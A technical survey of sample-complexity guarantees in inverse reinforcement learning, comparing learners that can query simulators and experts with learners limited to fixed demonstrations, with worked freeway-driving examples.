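# Inverse reinforcement learning guarantees: queryable simulators and experts versus fixed human demonstrations

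## Rewards, demonstrations and the questions a learner may ask

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives numerical scores to actions and situations, and IRL looks for one under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as a way to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Russell and others have also proposed a more ambitious use, having AI systems learn human values through IRL, according to an Alignment Forum post by Owain Evans and a co-author.

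Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) remark in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people are uncomfortable when asked to describe their intent and much more at ease demonstrating what they think is right. A reward may also stay useful when the setting changes, because one can use it to plan again for a different road or robot. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, infers no reward and yields only a rule for which action to take in each situation.

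Since 2021 theorists have worked out how much data it takes to recover every reward that fits an expert's behaviour. Many of their proofs let the learner, the algorithm that infers the rewards, query what would happen after any action in any situation and what the expert would do there. Real projects often allow neither kind of query. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) describe learning a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed from previously collected trajectories of cars at freeway entry ramps. Nobody can ask those drivers what they would have done with a lorry in the way. How much of the theory still holds in such a case depends partly on definitions, which differ between papers.

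### A decision process with the reward left out

The standard model is a Markov decision process. IRL theorists use a version without a reward, written (S, A, p, H). S is the set of states, the situations a decision-maker can be in, and A is the set of actions. In formulas about data, S and A instead stand for the number of states and actions. The transition model p gives the probability pₕ(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s at step h leads to state s′. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on earlier history. On the freeway ramp, a state might record the car's speed and the gap in the next lane, the actions might be to accelerate, brake or hold steady, and the transition model would cover how the other cars respond. Many authors add a distribution over starting states, and some replace the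 horizon with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, where πₕ(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s at step h. The expert policy, πᴱ, is the one the demonstrator follows, though the demonstrator need not be highly skilled.

Once someone supplies a reward rₕ(s, a), usually a number between −1 and 1, every action has a value. It is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

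Qₕ(s, a) = E[ Σ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) | sₕ = s, aₕ = a ], where the sum runs from t = h to t = H.

The value of a state, Vₕ(s), is the average of Qₕ(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose. A policy is optimal in a state if no action has a higher value than the state does, that is, if Qₕ(s, a) ≤ Vₕ(s) for every a.

An IRL problem consists of an expert policy and a decision process without a reward. Solving it means finding a reward that makes the expert policy optimal. In practice, the learner knows neither the transition model nor the expert policy and must estimate both from samples.

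Strict optimality is one of several assumptions that can connect the expert's behaviour to the reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, list others, including that the expert is "Boltzmann rational", choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and that the expert falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. The same behaviour implies different rewards under different assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study data from several imperfect demonstrators, which they regard as the usual situation when robot operators differ in proficiency or when many human raters supervise a language model.

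### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude from this that finding one fitting reward is trivial and cannot be the goal. Any other constant reward also fits, as does one that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) mention in *Offline Inverse RL*, which assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. Infinitely many rewards would fit even if the expert policy were known exactly, so more demonstrations do not solve the problem.

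Empty rewards like these can simply be discarded, but rewards that describe real and different motives are harder to rule out. Suppose a driver on the ramp is alongside a tight gap and always waits. Waiting brings the car level with a roomy gap, whereas merging at once leaves it squeezed between two others. One possible reward gives 1 for waiting and 0 for anything else, which describes a driver who likes to wait. Another gives −0.2 for waiting and 1 for reaching the roomy gap, which describes a driver who dislikes waiting but tolerates it because it yields 0.8 in total, while merging at once yields 0. Both rewards make waiting optimal, so both fit all the behaviour observed so far. But on a ramp where no roomy gap is coming, the driver would still wait under the first reward and would merge at once under the second.

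For two decades researchers dealt with the ambiguity by adding a rule for picking one reward. Ng and Russell favoured the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, and later researchers proposed rules based on margins or entropy. In 2021 Metelli and co-authors suggested estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the observed policy, called the feasible reward set, and choosing among them later. Most recent guarantees concern this set.

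Two definitions of the set are in circulation. Metelli and colleagues require the expert policy to be optimal in every state and at every step:

{ r : Qₕ(s, a) ≤ Vₕ(s) for all s, a and h }, with Q and V computed for the expert policy.

Lazzati and colleagues, in the paper on offline IRL, require only that the expert collect the largest possible expected total from the start:

{ r : J(πᴱ; r) = max J(π; r) over all policies π }, where J is the expected total reward over an episode.

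Any reward that satisfies the stricter definition also satisfies the looser one. The two differ in how they treat states the expert never reaches. If a driver never ends up on the grass verge, the stricter definition still requires the driver's policy to be optimal there, so a learner must find out what that policy is. The looser definition has no requirement there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the looser definition is enough if the aim is to train a policy that performs well from the start. It is also the more natural choice for someone who has only recordings.

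The strict set has an explicit formula, which Metelli and colleagues take over from earlier work. A reward belongs to the set exactly when, for some function V of states and steps and some non-negative function A,

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] − Aₕ(s, a) · 1{the expert never plays a in s at step h}.

The expectation is over the next state s′, V is zero after the last step, and the final factor equals 1 if the expert never plays the action and 0 otherwise. V can be read as how good each state is, and A as a penalty on actions the expert avoids. The driver who puts up with waiting fits this formula. If V is 0.8 at the tight gap, 1 at the roomy gap and 0 when squeezed, and the penalty on merging is 0.8, the formula gives −0.2 for waiting and 0 for merging. The set is large because V and A can vary freely, apart from any bounds on the reward. The only parts of the formula that come from the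 world are which actions the expert ever plays, regardless of how often, and where each action leads.

### What a guarantee promises

A finite sample will not reveal the feasible set exactly, so theorists aim for a guarantee that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner outputs an estimated set R̂, and the guarantee is that

P( distance(R, R̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the true set, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate lies within 0.1 of the truth at least 95 times in 100. The promise has to hold for every problem in the class under study, including the most awkward. The sample complexity is the number of samples the learner collects before it can make the promise.

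The Hausdorff distance is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of rewards are. It is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. A small value means that every true candidate is close to some reward in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set is close to a true candidate.

Papers still differ in how they compare two individual rewards. Metelli and colleagues take the largest difference at any state, action and step. Zhao and colleagues compare the values that a policy obtains under the two rewards, averaged over the states that policy visits. A state that the policy rarely visits counts in full under the first measure but very little under the second, so values of ε are not comparable between the papers. Some theorems also measure data in single queries and others in whole episodes. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025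 thesis, states that playing out one episode in a simulator takes H single queries.

### One name for two oracles

Theory papers often assume a "generative model", a term from ordinary reinforcement learning for a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kearns and Singh in 1999. It explains that a learner that can start anywhere does not have to explore, so theorists can study the difficulty of learning separately from exploration. Kevin Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, calls it the most favourable way of collecting data. It is rather rare outside theory. Most algorithms, according to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), start from an initial state and move forward, much as one learns in the real world.

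In IRL the phrase has a second meaning, which also covers queries to the expert. In the set-up of Metelli and colleagues, the learner names a state, an action and a step, and receives a next state drawn from the transition model and an action drawn from the expert policy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) defines its query in the same way. Since one query draws on two sources, it helps to name them separately. An environment oracle returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner names. An expert oracle returns an action, drawn from one fixed policy, for any state the learner names.

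The environment oracle and the expert oracle are both samplers mathematically, but they have little in common in practice. An environment oracle is software that a project may already own. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, note that accurate models and simulators are common in robotics, but the reward is hard to write down.

An expert oracle is usually a person, and the definition is demanding. The person's answers must come from the same policy they follow when acting, whatever the state and however many questions came before. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) remarks that an expert's policy may reasonably be undefined in states the expert never visits. An experienced driver, for example, probably has no settled habit for entering a ramp backwards. Lazzati and colleagues call the freedom to query the expert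 at will "clearly unrealistic in most practical applications".

Zhao and colleagues use a less demanding kind of question. The expert only has to judge whether a given action is one they might take, rather than supply an action.

### Five forms of access

Pulling the two oracles apart gives a range of situations, from a learner that may ask anything to one that may ask nothing.

| Form of access | What the learner can find out about the environment | What it can find out from the expert | Everyday example |
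|---|---|---|---|
| Both oracles at any state | The result of any action in any state | An action in any state | A chess student sets up any position, tries any move against a computer, and asks a coach what the coach would play |
| Online access with expert answers along the way | The results of its own actions, in states it reaches from the start | An action in each state it reaches | A learner driver sets off from the kerb while an instructor says at each moment what the instructor would do |
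| Fixed demonstrations plus a simulator | The result of any action in any state | Only what the recordings show | An airline has logs of a retired captain's landings, and a flight simulator |
| Fixed demonstrations plus other recorded behaviour | The results of actions that the expert or others happened to take | Only what the recordings show | Roadside cameras filmed one experienced driver and many other motorists on the same ramp |
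| Fixed demonstrations alone | The results of the expert's own actions | Only what the recordings show | A family has home videos of a grandmother baking bread |

With online access, the learner has to reach a state before it can ask about it, and getting there may be dangerous. Lazzati and colleagues give the examples of damaging a helicopter and injuring people while learning to drive. Some simulators can return only to states the learner has already visited, as when a player reloads a saved game. At the other extreme, Rajaraman and colleagues study learners that know the transition probabilities exactly, which is more than any finite number of simulator calls can provide.

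The last three rows all involve a fixed record. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) defines this "offline" setting in the usual way, with the learner working from a dataset collected beforehand and gathering nothing more. Offline data can still be of different kinds. Lazzati and colleagues assume two sets of trajectories, one from the expert and one from a behaviour policy, which is whatever policy generated the other recorded states and actions. Zhao and colleagues also use states from a behaviour policy, but each of those states comes with feedback from the expert. Unless the behaviour policy is the expert's own, someone must have gone through the footage of other motorists and noted what the experienced driver would have done in their place. An ordinary archive does not contain such notes.

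No single kind of evidence covers all five rows. Theorems establish how many samples are enough, or how many any method needs, provided the expert and the environment match the assumptions. When a program acts as the expert, the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure the error directly, but the program's answers come from a policy by construction, and a person's may not. Only studies with human participants can show how people respond when a learner chooses the question. Field records such as the freeway trajectories come from people's ordinary activity, so they reflect people's habits and may have gaps. Nobody knows the true reward behind these records, so a researcher can test whether an inferred reward predicts what other drivers do, but cannot compare it with the true one.

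## Guarantees when the expert answers in every state the learner picks or reaches

The sharpest theorems in inverse reinforcement learning assume that the learner can query both a simulator and an expert. They are still useful to projects without this access because they show how much the learner needs from the simulator and how much from the expert.

### Which oracle supplies which part of the reward

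Written compactly, the formula for feasible rewards is

r = V − PV − A · 1{the expert never plays a},

where PV is the average of V over the states an action may lead to. V and A are free choices, so the learner has only P and the indicator to estimate. For P, the effect of each action, it needs the environment oracle and no help from the expert. The indicator depends on the expert alone, and no amount of simulation will reveal it. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues drew attention to this split in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), the paper that began this line of work, and used it to trace the two sources of error separately.

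How much the learner must know about the expert depends on the direction in which the true and estimated reward sets are compared. The first direction requires every true feasible reward to have a close match in the estimated set. An error about the expert prevents this only if the learner credits the expert with an action the expert never plays, because the estimated formula then cannot include a penalty on that action. Knowing one action the expert does play in each state is enough to avoid this error. The other direction requires every estimated reward to have a close match in the true set. This fails if the learner has missed an action the expert plays, so the learner needs the complete list. A deterministic expert always does the same thing in the same state, so one answer per state is enough in both directions. The 2021 theorems assume a deterministic expert.

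### How estimation errors become reward errors

The 2021 guarantee covered one chosen reward in the true set and one in the estimated set. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues extended it to all of them at once, using the Hausdorff distance between the sets. Their central result is a bound on that distance:

distance(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

Here ρ measures how far the estimated problem is from the true one. It is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

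(H − h + 1) · ( mismatch + Σ | pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) | ).

The mismatch is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action, and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the errors in the estimated probabilities of the next states. The factor in front is the number of steps left, because a mistake about where an action leads can distort all later reward. This property is called Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the problem causes at most a proportionally small change in the answer.

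With ten steps to go, keeping the reward sets within 0.1 of each other requires the errors in each set of next-state probabilities to add up to no more than about 0.005. The learner can reach this strict limit gradually by sampling more. A mismatch, however, cannot shrink gradually, and even one raises both ρ and the bound to at least 1. Two rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

Continuity also depends on leaving the rewards unrestricted, apart from their range. Metelli and colleagues show that it fails under several restrictions common in practice, such as requiring rewards to depend only on the state. For example, an expert might pick an action that leads to place X with probability 0.501 and to place Y otherwise, when every other action leads to each with probability 0.5. If rewards depend only on the place, this choice implies that X is at least as good as Y. A learner that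 estimates the probability as 0.499 concludes the reverse, and its reward set lies at a distance of at least 1 from the true one. Since the true probability can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, no fixed number of samples rules out this error. Continuity fails in the same way for rewards that must stay the same at every step, and for rewards that must separate the expert's action from the others by a set margin.

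### Sampling every state, action and step

Given continuity, a very simple algorithm is enough. Metelli and colleagues analyse one called US-IRL, for "uniform sampling", which works as follows.

1. Call the environment oracle once for every combination of state, action and step, SAH calls in all.
2. Estimate each transition probability as the fraction of calls that led to that next state.
3. For each combination, compute an error width, 2√2 · (H − h + 1) · √(β/n), where n is the number of calls so far and β = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) · log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).
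4. If every width is at most ε, stop. Otherwise go back and sample everything once more.

The output is the reward formula with the estimated transitions in place of the true ones. The main theorem assumes the expert's policy is known, and an appendix extends the analysis to include queries to the expert.

With probability at least 1 − δ, US-IRL stops after at most

(8H³SA/ε²) · ( log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) · C )

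calls, where C is a logarithmic factor. The pieces are easy to account for. There are SAH combinations to sample. Each needs a number of calls proportional to H²/ε², because the width is proportional to H/√n and has to fall below ε. The extra S arises because the guarantee covers every reward at once. For a single reward, V is fixed and the learner only has to estimate one average, PV. When V can be anything, it has to know the whole distribution over S possible next states.

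Could a cleverer algorithm do much better? Metelli and colleagues prove that none can in the worst case. Any algorithm with the PAC guarantee needs, on some problem, an expected number of samples of order

Ω( (H³SA/ε²) · ( log(1/δ) + S ) ).

The symbol Ω means "at least this, up to a constant". *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gave an earlier lower bound of order S log S trajectories, but for identifying one state-only reward, not the whole feasible set.

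The proof builds problems that look almost alike but have different feasible sets. In some of them, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal chance, except one action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The expert does not play that action, so a feasible reward must offset its advantage, and the learner must find out which action it is. This takes about H²/ε² · log(1/δ) samples for each action. In other problems, each action can lead to many next states, some slightly more likely than others. The number of possible patterns of these probabilities grows exponentially with S, and telling them apart accounts for the S in the bound. Metelli and colleagues then repeat these constructions at every state and step. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and H³ falls to H² in both bounds.

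### Billions of simulator calls and a thousand answers

Consider a modest problem with S = 100 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps, where ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Ignoring constants, H³SA/ε² is 50 million and log(1/δ) + S is about 103. Their product is about 5 billion samples, or roughly a million for each of the 5,000 combinations of state, action and step.

The 5 billion figure shows only the order of growth. The lower bound requires H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32, so it doesn't quite cover the example. With H = 12 and δ = 0.03 instead, the full formulas give a lower bound of about 1.8 million samples and an upper bound of about 775 billion. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but they leave a wide range for the actual number of samples.

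Each of the 5 billion queries in this theory returns both a next state and an expert action, but a deterministic expert needs to answer only once for each state and step, as Metelli and colleagues note, because any further answers would be repeats. That makes HS = 1,000 answers here, or 100 if the expert's policy does not change from step to step. With 1,000 answers, there are about 5 million simulator calls for each answer.

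The person's task is large because every added state requires an answer at each step. Greater precision requires more simulation but no more answers from a deterministic expert. On the freeway ramp, ten speeds and ten gap sizes make 100 states. Recording whether the road is wet, whether it is dark and whether the vehicle ahead is a lorry makes 800. Over ten steps, the driver must then give 8,000 answers, many about situations the driver has never met.

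Experts who act at random owe more. One answer from such an expert reveals one action they play but not whether they play others. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every action the expert ever plays in a state has at least some known minimum probability. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption and call the minimum Δ. The chance of missing such an action in n answers is at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ, so pushing it below δ takes

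n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − Δ))

answers in each state and at each step. The table below multiplies this by HS for the random experts, again with constants and minor logarithms dropped.

| Problem | Simulator calls | Expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| The example, deterministic expert | 5 billion | 1,000 |
| Error tolerance halved to 0.05 | 21 billion | 1,000 |
| Actions doubled to 10 | 10 billion | 1,000 |
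| States doubled to 200 | 20 billion | 2,000 |
| Random expert, Δ = 0.1 | 5 billion | 28,000 |
| Random expert, Δ = 0.01 | 5 billion | 300,000 |

At ten seconds per answer, 1,000 answers take just under three hours and 300,000 take more than 800 hours. Most samples still come from the simulator, but if the expert's answers are slightly random, the learner can need more of them than a person is willing to give, even with plenty of computing time left.

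If Δ may be arbitrarily small, the problem cannot be learned, because a rare action counts as much as a common one. The theory assumes that an expert plays only optimal actions, so any two actions the expert plays in the same state must be equally good. Suppose the expert always brakes in some state. A reward of 1 for braking and −1 for accelerating is then feasible. If the expert instead accelerates there once in a thousand times, the two actions must have equal value, and when both lead to the same place, the nearest feasible reward is 1 away from the first. This assumption fits people badly. A driver's foot may slip once in a thousand merges, and under the theory, the slip would be evidence that accelerating was as good as braking.

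Zhao and colleagues allow the learner to ask a yes-or-no question about whether the expert might take a given action. The number of questions needed then no longer depends on Δ, because the learner can ask about a rare action directly instead of waiting for it to appear. In the example, that would mean one question for each state, action and step, or 5,000 in all. This assumes that people can accurately report which actions they would sometimes take.

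### When the learner has to reach a state before asking

A learner with online access can no longer be guaranteed to learn the reward accurately in every state, since some states may be almost impossible to reach. Theorists therefore measure error in ways that give such states little weight.

AceIRL, from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was the first algorithm with a guarantee for this setting. The paper illustrates the task with an agent at a junction of four paths, each leading to a different object, one of which is a treasure. A human recommends a path. The human might like the treasure best but recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach, so the agent has to explore the paths before it can interpret the advice. The agent receives an action from the expert at every state it visits.

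AceIRL keeps an error width Cₕ(s, a) for each state, action and step, which shrinks as visits accumulate. It then adds up the widths along the routes it might take from there:

Eₕ(s, a) = Cₕ(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · max Eₕ₊₁(s′, a′),

with a cap at the largest error possible. The sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions. This has the same form as the value of an action in ordinary reinforcement learning, with uncertainty in the place of reward. The simplest version of AceIRL plans the route with the most uncertainty on it, follows that route, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when four times the value of E at the start is at most ε.

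The full version predicts how much a route would reduce uncertainty, instead of heading for wherever uncertainty is high now, and ignores policies that already look clearly worse than the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, both versions need at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples. The same paper derives the same bound for uniform sampling with a simulator, so losing the simulator does not raise this worst-case bound. The full version can need fewer samples when the best action is much better than the others.

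Zhao and colleagues object to how AceIRL's guarantee defines error. The definition compares policies. The learner plans with a recovered reward in its own estimated environment, then checks how well the resulting policy scores in the true environment under some true feasible reward. The recovered reward itself is never used in the true environment. Zhao and colleagues prove that an estimated problem can have an error of 0 on this measure even when its rewards are at a distance of 1 from the true ones on their own measure.

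The driver who waits beside a tight gap shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner knows that the driver waits but has the outcomes the wrong way round, believing that waiting leaves the car squeezed and that merging at once leads to the roomy gap. Its estimated set then includes a reward of −0.2 for waiting and 1 for being squeezed, since in its mistaken model a driver with that reward would wait. On the real ramp, such a driver would merge at once. Yet the learner passes both halves of AceIRL's test:

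- Every true reward needs a partner in the estimated set. A reward of 1 for doing what the driver does and 0 for anything else will serve, because planning with it reproduces the driver's behaviour in any environment.
- Every estimated reward needs a partner in the true set. The all-zero reward will serve, because under it every policy scores the same.

The objection is to the theorem's guarantee more than to AceIRL itself. The algorithm's stopping rule depends on how well it has estimated the transitions, so it would not normally stop with the outcomes reversed. But the guarantee is about behaviour on this ramp, and someone who wants to use the reward on another ramp needs a guarantee about the reward.

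Zhao and colleagues compare rewards more directly. They put the same V and A into the true formula and the estimated one, and measure how much the two resulting rewards differ in value along any policy's path. With V equal to 0.8 at the tight gap, 1 at the roomy gap and 0 when squeezed, the reward for waiting is −0.2 in the true environment and 0.8 in the reversed one, an error of 1.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), has two stages. It first explores without regard to any reward, looking for a policy that visits every state and action about as well as the environment permits. Then it follows that policy for K episodes, collects the expert's answer at each step, thins the data and passes them to an offline algorithm called RLP, which lowers each reward where data are scarce. RLE guarantees an error of at most ε, and estimated rewards that never exceed the true ones,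 after a number of episodes of order

H⁴SA · log N/ε² + H²SA/(Δε).

log N measures how varied the choices of V are, and is at most about S when V is unrestricted. The term with Δ is the number of samples needed to learn which actions the expert plays, and it disappears if the expert answers yes-or-no questions. This term grows only as 1/ε, while the number of samples needed to learn the transitions grows as 1/ε², so high precision mainly requires learning more about the environment, as with the simulator.

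Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H³SA · min(S, A)/ε² episodes in the worst case. RLE is therefore close to the best possible, up to powers of H and logarithms, when there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far fewer actions than states. The theorem holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ in the running example. It therefore shows how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, but gives no usable figure for a tolerance of 0.1.

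Online access leaves much of the person's task unchanged. A learner can store a deterministic expert's answers, so the person still has to answer at most once for each state and step that the learner reaches. This count excludes states that no policy can reach, but it includes states that the expert would avoid, because the guarantee covers every policy and exploration takes the learner wherever its actions can lead. On the real ramp, for example, a learner would have to squeeze between two cars before it could ask the driver what to do there.

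An active learner can choose the dynamics under which the expert acts, rather than the state, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Why the expert cannot skip states

A thousand answers is feasible, but real problems may have millions of states, or a continuum of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods handle such problems by assuming structure. In a linear Markov decision process, for example, each state-action pair has a short list of d known features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner can then apply what it learns in one state to others, and the number of samples it needs depends on d rather than on the number of states, S.

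One might hope for the same in IRL, and half of the hope is justified. If the learner already knows the expert's policy everywhere, an algorithm can estimate the feasible set with a number of simulator calls that does not depend on S. But in *Reward Compatibility* Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner has to discover the policy, any algorithm with the PAC guarantee needs at least S calls to the expert on some linear problem. An earlier version of the result appeared in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*

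The proof compares two kinds of expert in a small example. Each episode lasts one step and can start in any of S states. There are two actions and a single feature, which equals 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. A linear reward therefore gives some number θ to action 1 and 0 to action 2, with the same θ in every state.

- One expert plays action 1 in every state. This is optimal whenever θ is at least 0, so every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible.
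- Another plays action 1 everywhere except in one state, where it plays action 2. Action 1 must be at least as good as action 2, and action 2 at least as good as action 1, so only θ = 0 is feasible.

The two feasible sets are a fixed distance apart. A learner that has asked in fewer than S states and received "action 1" every time cannot determine whether the exception lies in a state it skipped. If ε is less than half the distance between the sets, any set it outputs will be wrong for at least one of the two experts. A learner that picks its states at random and tolerates a failure probability of δ can save only about a fraction δ of the questions.

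A simulator does not help here because the episode ends after one action, so there are no transitions to learn, and the learner knows everything about the environment from the start. The looser definition of the feasible set, which ignores states the expert never reaches, does not help either, because the expert may start in any state. The problem is hard because linear structure constrains the rewards and the transitions but not how the expert's choices vary from state to state. Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts who fall short of the optimum by a bounded amount, and to a related model in which only the transitions have linear structure.

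The example also suggests that the requirement may be stricter than most users need. If all starting states are equally likely, the second expert loses only θ/S by playing action 2 in the exceptional state. With a million states and θ = 1, the loss is one millionth, but the feasible set excludes that reward just as it excludes one under which the expert is wrong in almost every state. Lazzati and colleagues address this by grading rewards by how much the expert loses under them, a measure they call reward compatibility. Under this measure, the reward with θ = 1 is very nearly right.

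## What a fixed record can determine about the reward

The guarantees so far rely on a learner that can query a simulator, an expert or both. A learner with a fixed record faces two difficulties. The record is finite, so estimates from it contain sampling error, which more recordings of the same kind would reduce. It also has gaps that such recordings would not fill. If a driver never takes a particular exit, for example, more recordings of that driver add no information about the exit.

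To isolate the effect of gaps in the data, suppose the learner has unlimited recordings. It then knows exactly what the expert does in every state the expert reaches and where every recorded action leads. The conclusions it can draw depend on coverage, meaning how well the recordings include the states and actions that matter for the conclusion. Coverage is partial when some of these states or actions are missing.

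### States the expert never enters

Under partial coverage, no learner can recover the stricter feasible set, which contains only rewards that make the expert policy optimal in every state. Suppose two drivers merge in exactly the same way, but if the car slid onto the grass verge, one would brake and the other would accelerate. Neither car ever slides, so the recordings are identical. The feasible sets still differ, because a reward that makes braking on the verge strictly better than accelerating fits only the driver who would brake. A learner must output the same set for both drivers, and one set cannot be arbitrarily close to two different sets.

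Lazzati and colleagues prove in their offline IRL paper that recovery fails even if the learner knows the expert's action in every state. Their proof uses two environments that agree on everything the record covers and differ only in where one action missing from the record leads. The two environments produce recordings with the same distribution but have different feasible sets. With a small enough ε and a δ below 1/2, a PAC guarantee would require the learner to give two incompatible answers on the same data, each with probability above 1/2, however many recordings there are.

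Under the looser definition, a reward fits the expert if the expert collects the largest expected total from the start. Lazzati and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the expert's action is optimal in every state the expert reaches. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what the expert would do in other states, and recordings supply everything it needs to know about the expert's policy, at least when the expert is deterministic, as the paper assumes.

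### The road nobody took

The learner still needs to know about the environment. To judge whether the expert's action is optimal, it has to compare that action with the alternatives, which depends on which states the alternatives lead to.

Suppose a driver comes to a fork and always takes the main road, which ends at X. No recorded trip takes the side road, which might end at X or at another place, Y. One candidate reward gives 0 for taking the main road, 0.5 for taking the side road, 1 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y.

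- If the side road leads to Y, the main road earns 1 in total and the side road 0.5. The driver's choice is optimal, so the reward fits.
- If the side road leads to X, it earns 1.5 and the main road still earns 1. The driver's choice is not optimal, so the reward does not fit.

The recordings are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether this reward belongs to the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the looser set is also impossible to learn if some policy could reach a state missing from the record. A missing state does not affect which policies are optimal from the start if no trip can start there and no action leads there.

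### Rewards that certainly fit and rewards that might

Lazzati and colleagues respond by enclosing the feasible set between two sets that a learner can recover. Call an environment consistent with the record if every recorded action leads where the recordings show. Missing actions may lead anywhere. The inner set contains the rewards that fit in every consistent environment, and the outer set contains those that fit in at least one:

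inner set = ⋂ R(p′) and outer set = ⋃ R(p′), taken over all consistent transition models p′,

where R(p′) is the feasible set, on the looser definition, if p′ is the true transition model. The true environment is always one of the consistent ones, so the feasible set contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. If the record covers every action in every state at every step, only one environment is consistent and all three sets are the same.

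The table applies these definitions to four rewards at the fork. The first is the candidate above.

| Main road | Side road | X | Y | Totals if the side road leads to X | Totals if it leads to Y | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | main 1, side 1.5 | main 1, side 0.5 | Outer set only |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | main 1.5, side 1 | main 1.5, side 0 | Both sets |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | main 0.2, side 0.7 | main 0.2, side 0.5 | Neither set |
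| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | main 0.2, side 0 | main 0.2, side 1 | Outer set only |

Even a record with gaps can rule out a reward. The record here rules out the third, because a driver with that reward would take the side road wherever it led.

A computer can test a reward without checking every consistent environment. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the maximum and minimum that each missing action could earn by assuming that the action leads to the best or the worst possible next state. The reward belongs to the inner set if the expert's action always earns at least the maximum for every alternative, and to the outer set if it always earns at least the minimum. Under the first reward in the table, the main road earns 1 and the side road could earn anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the reward is in the outer set but not the inner set. The calculation takes time proportional to HS²A,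 or about 500,000 basic operations with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

No method can narrow the interval between the two sets. Suppose a learner reliably reported a larger inner set. Any extra reward in it must fail in some environment consistent with the recordings. The recordings would look the same in that environment, so the learner would wrongly report the reward there too. A similar argument shows that no learner can safely report a smaller outer set. Lazzati and colleagues provide two algorithms, IRLO and PIRLO, that estimate both sets from finite recordings.

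### Why certainty leads back to copying

When the record contains only the expert's own behaviour, the inner set turns out to be disappointing. Lazzati and colleagues call their result on this a bitter lesson. They prove that every reward in the inner set satisfies

rₕ(s, expert's action) ≥ rₕ(s, a)

for every action a, in every state s that the expert reaches at step h. A reward that certainly fits must pay the expert's action at least as much as any alternative at that very step, whatever happens later.

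The proof generalises the case in which the side road leads to X. For a reward to fit in a given environment, each alternative a must satisfy

rₕ(s, a) ≤ rₕ(s, expert's action) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′) | expert's action] − E[Vₕ₊₁(s′) | a],

where V is the value of the next state under the best policy. The record contains nothing about where a leads, so one consistent environment has it leading to the most valuable next state there is. The last expectation is then at least as large as the one before it, and their difference is zero or less. So a cannot pay more than the expert's action.

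The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The fourth reward in the table pays more for the main road than for the side road, yet it fails if the side road leads to Y. At the fork, a reward certainly fits exactly when

main − side ≥ max(0, Y − X),

with each name standing for the pay attached to it. The main road must pay at least as much as the side road and, if Y is worth more than X, must also make up the difference.

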